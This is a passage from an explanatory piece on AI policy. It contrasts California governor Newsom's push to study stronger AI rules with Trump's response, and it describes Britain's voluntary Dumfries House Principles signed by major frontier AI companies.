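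The most useful comparison is California, which depends on AI companies more than the country as a whole does. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, saw the same incidents in the same month, but he ordered officials to study stronger rules and said that regulation was compatible with growth. A government that depends on the industry therefore didn't have to respond as Trump did, although Newsom was about to leave office and only had to make recommendations.

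Britain's prime minister takes the danger of AI far more seriously than Trump does, but Britain also has no law that would make a frontier company slow down. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI, after King Charles invited people to a meeting in Scotland, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. A nonprofit drafted the principles, which are voluntary, like the White House accord.
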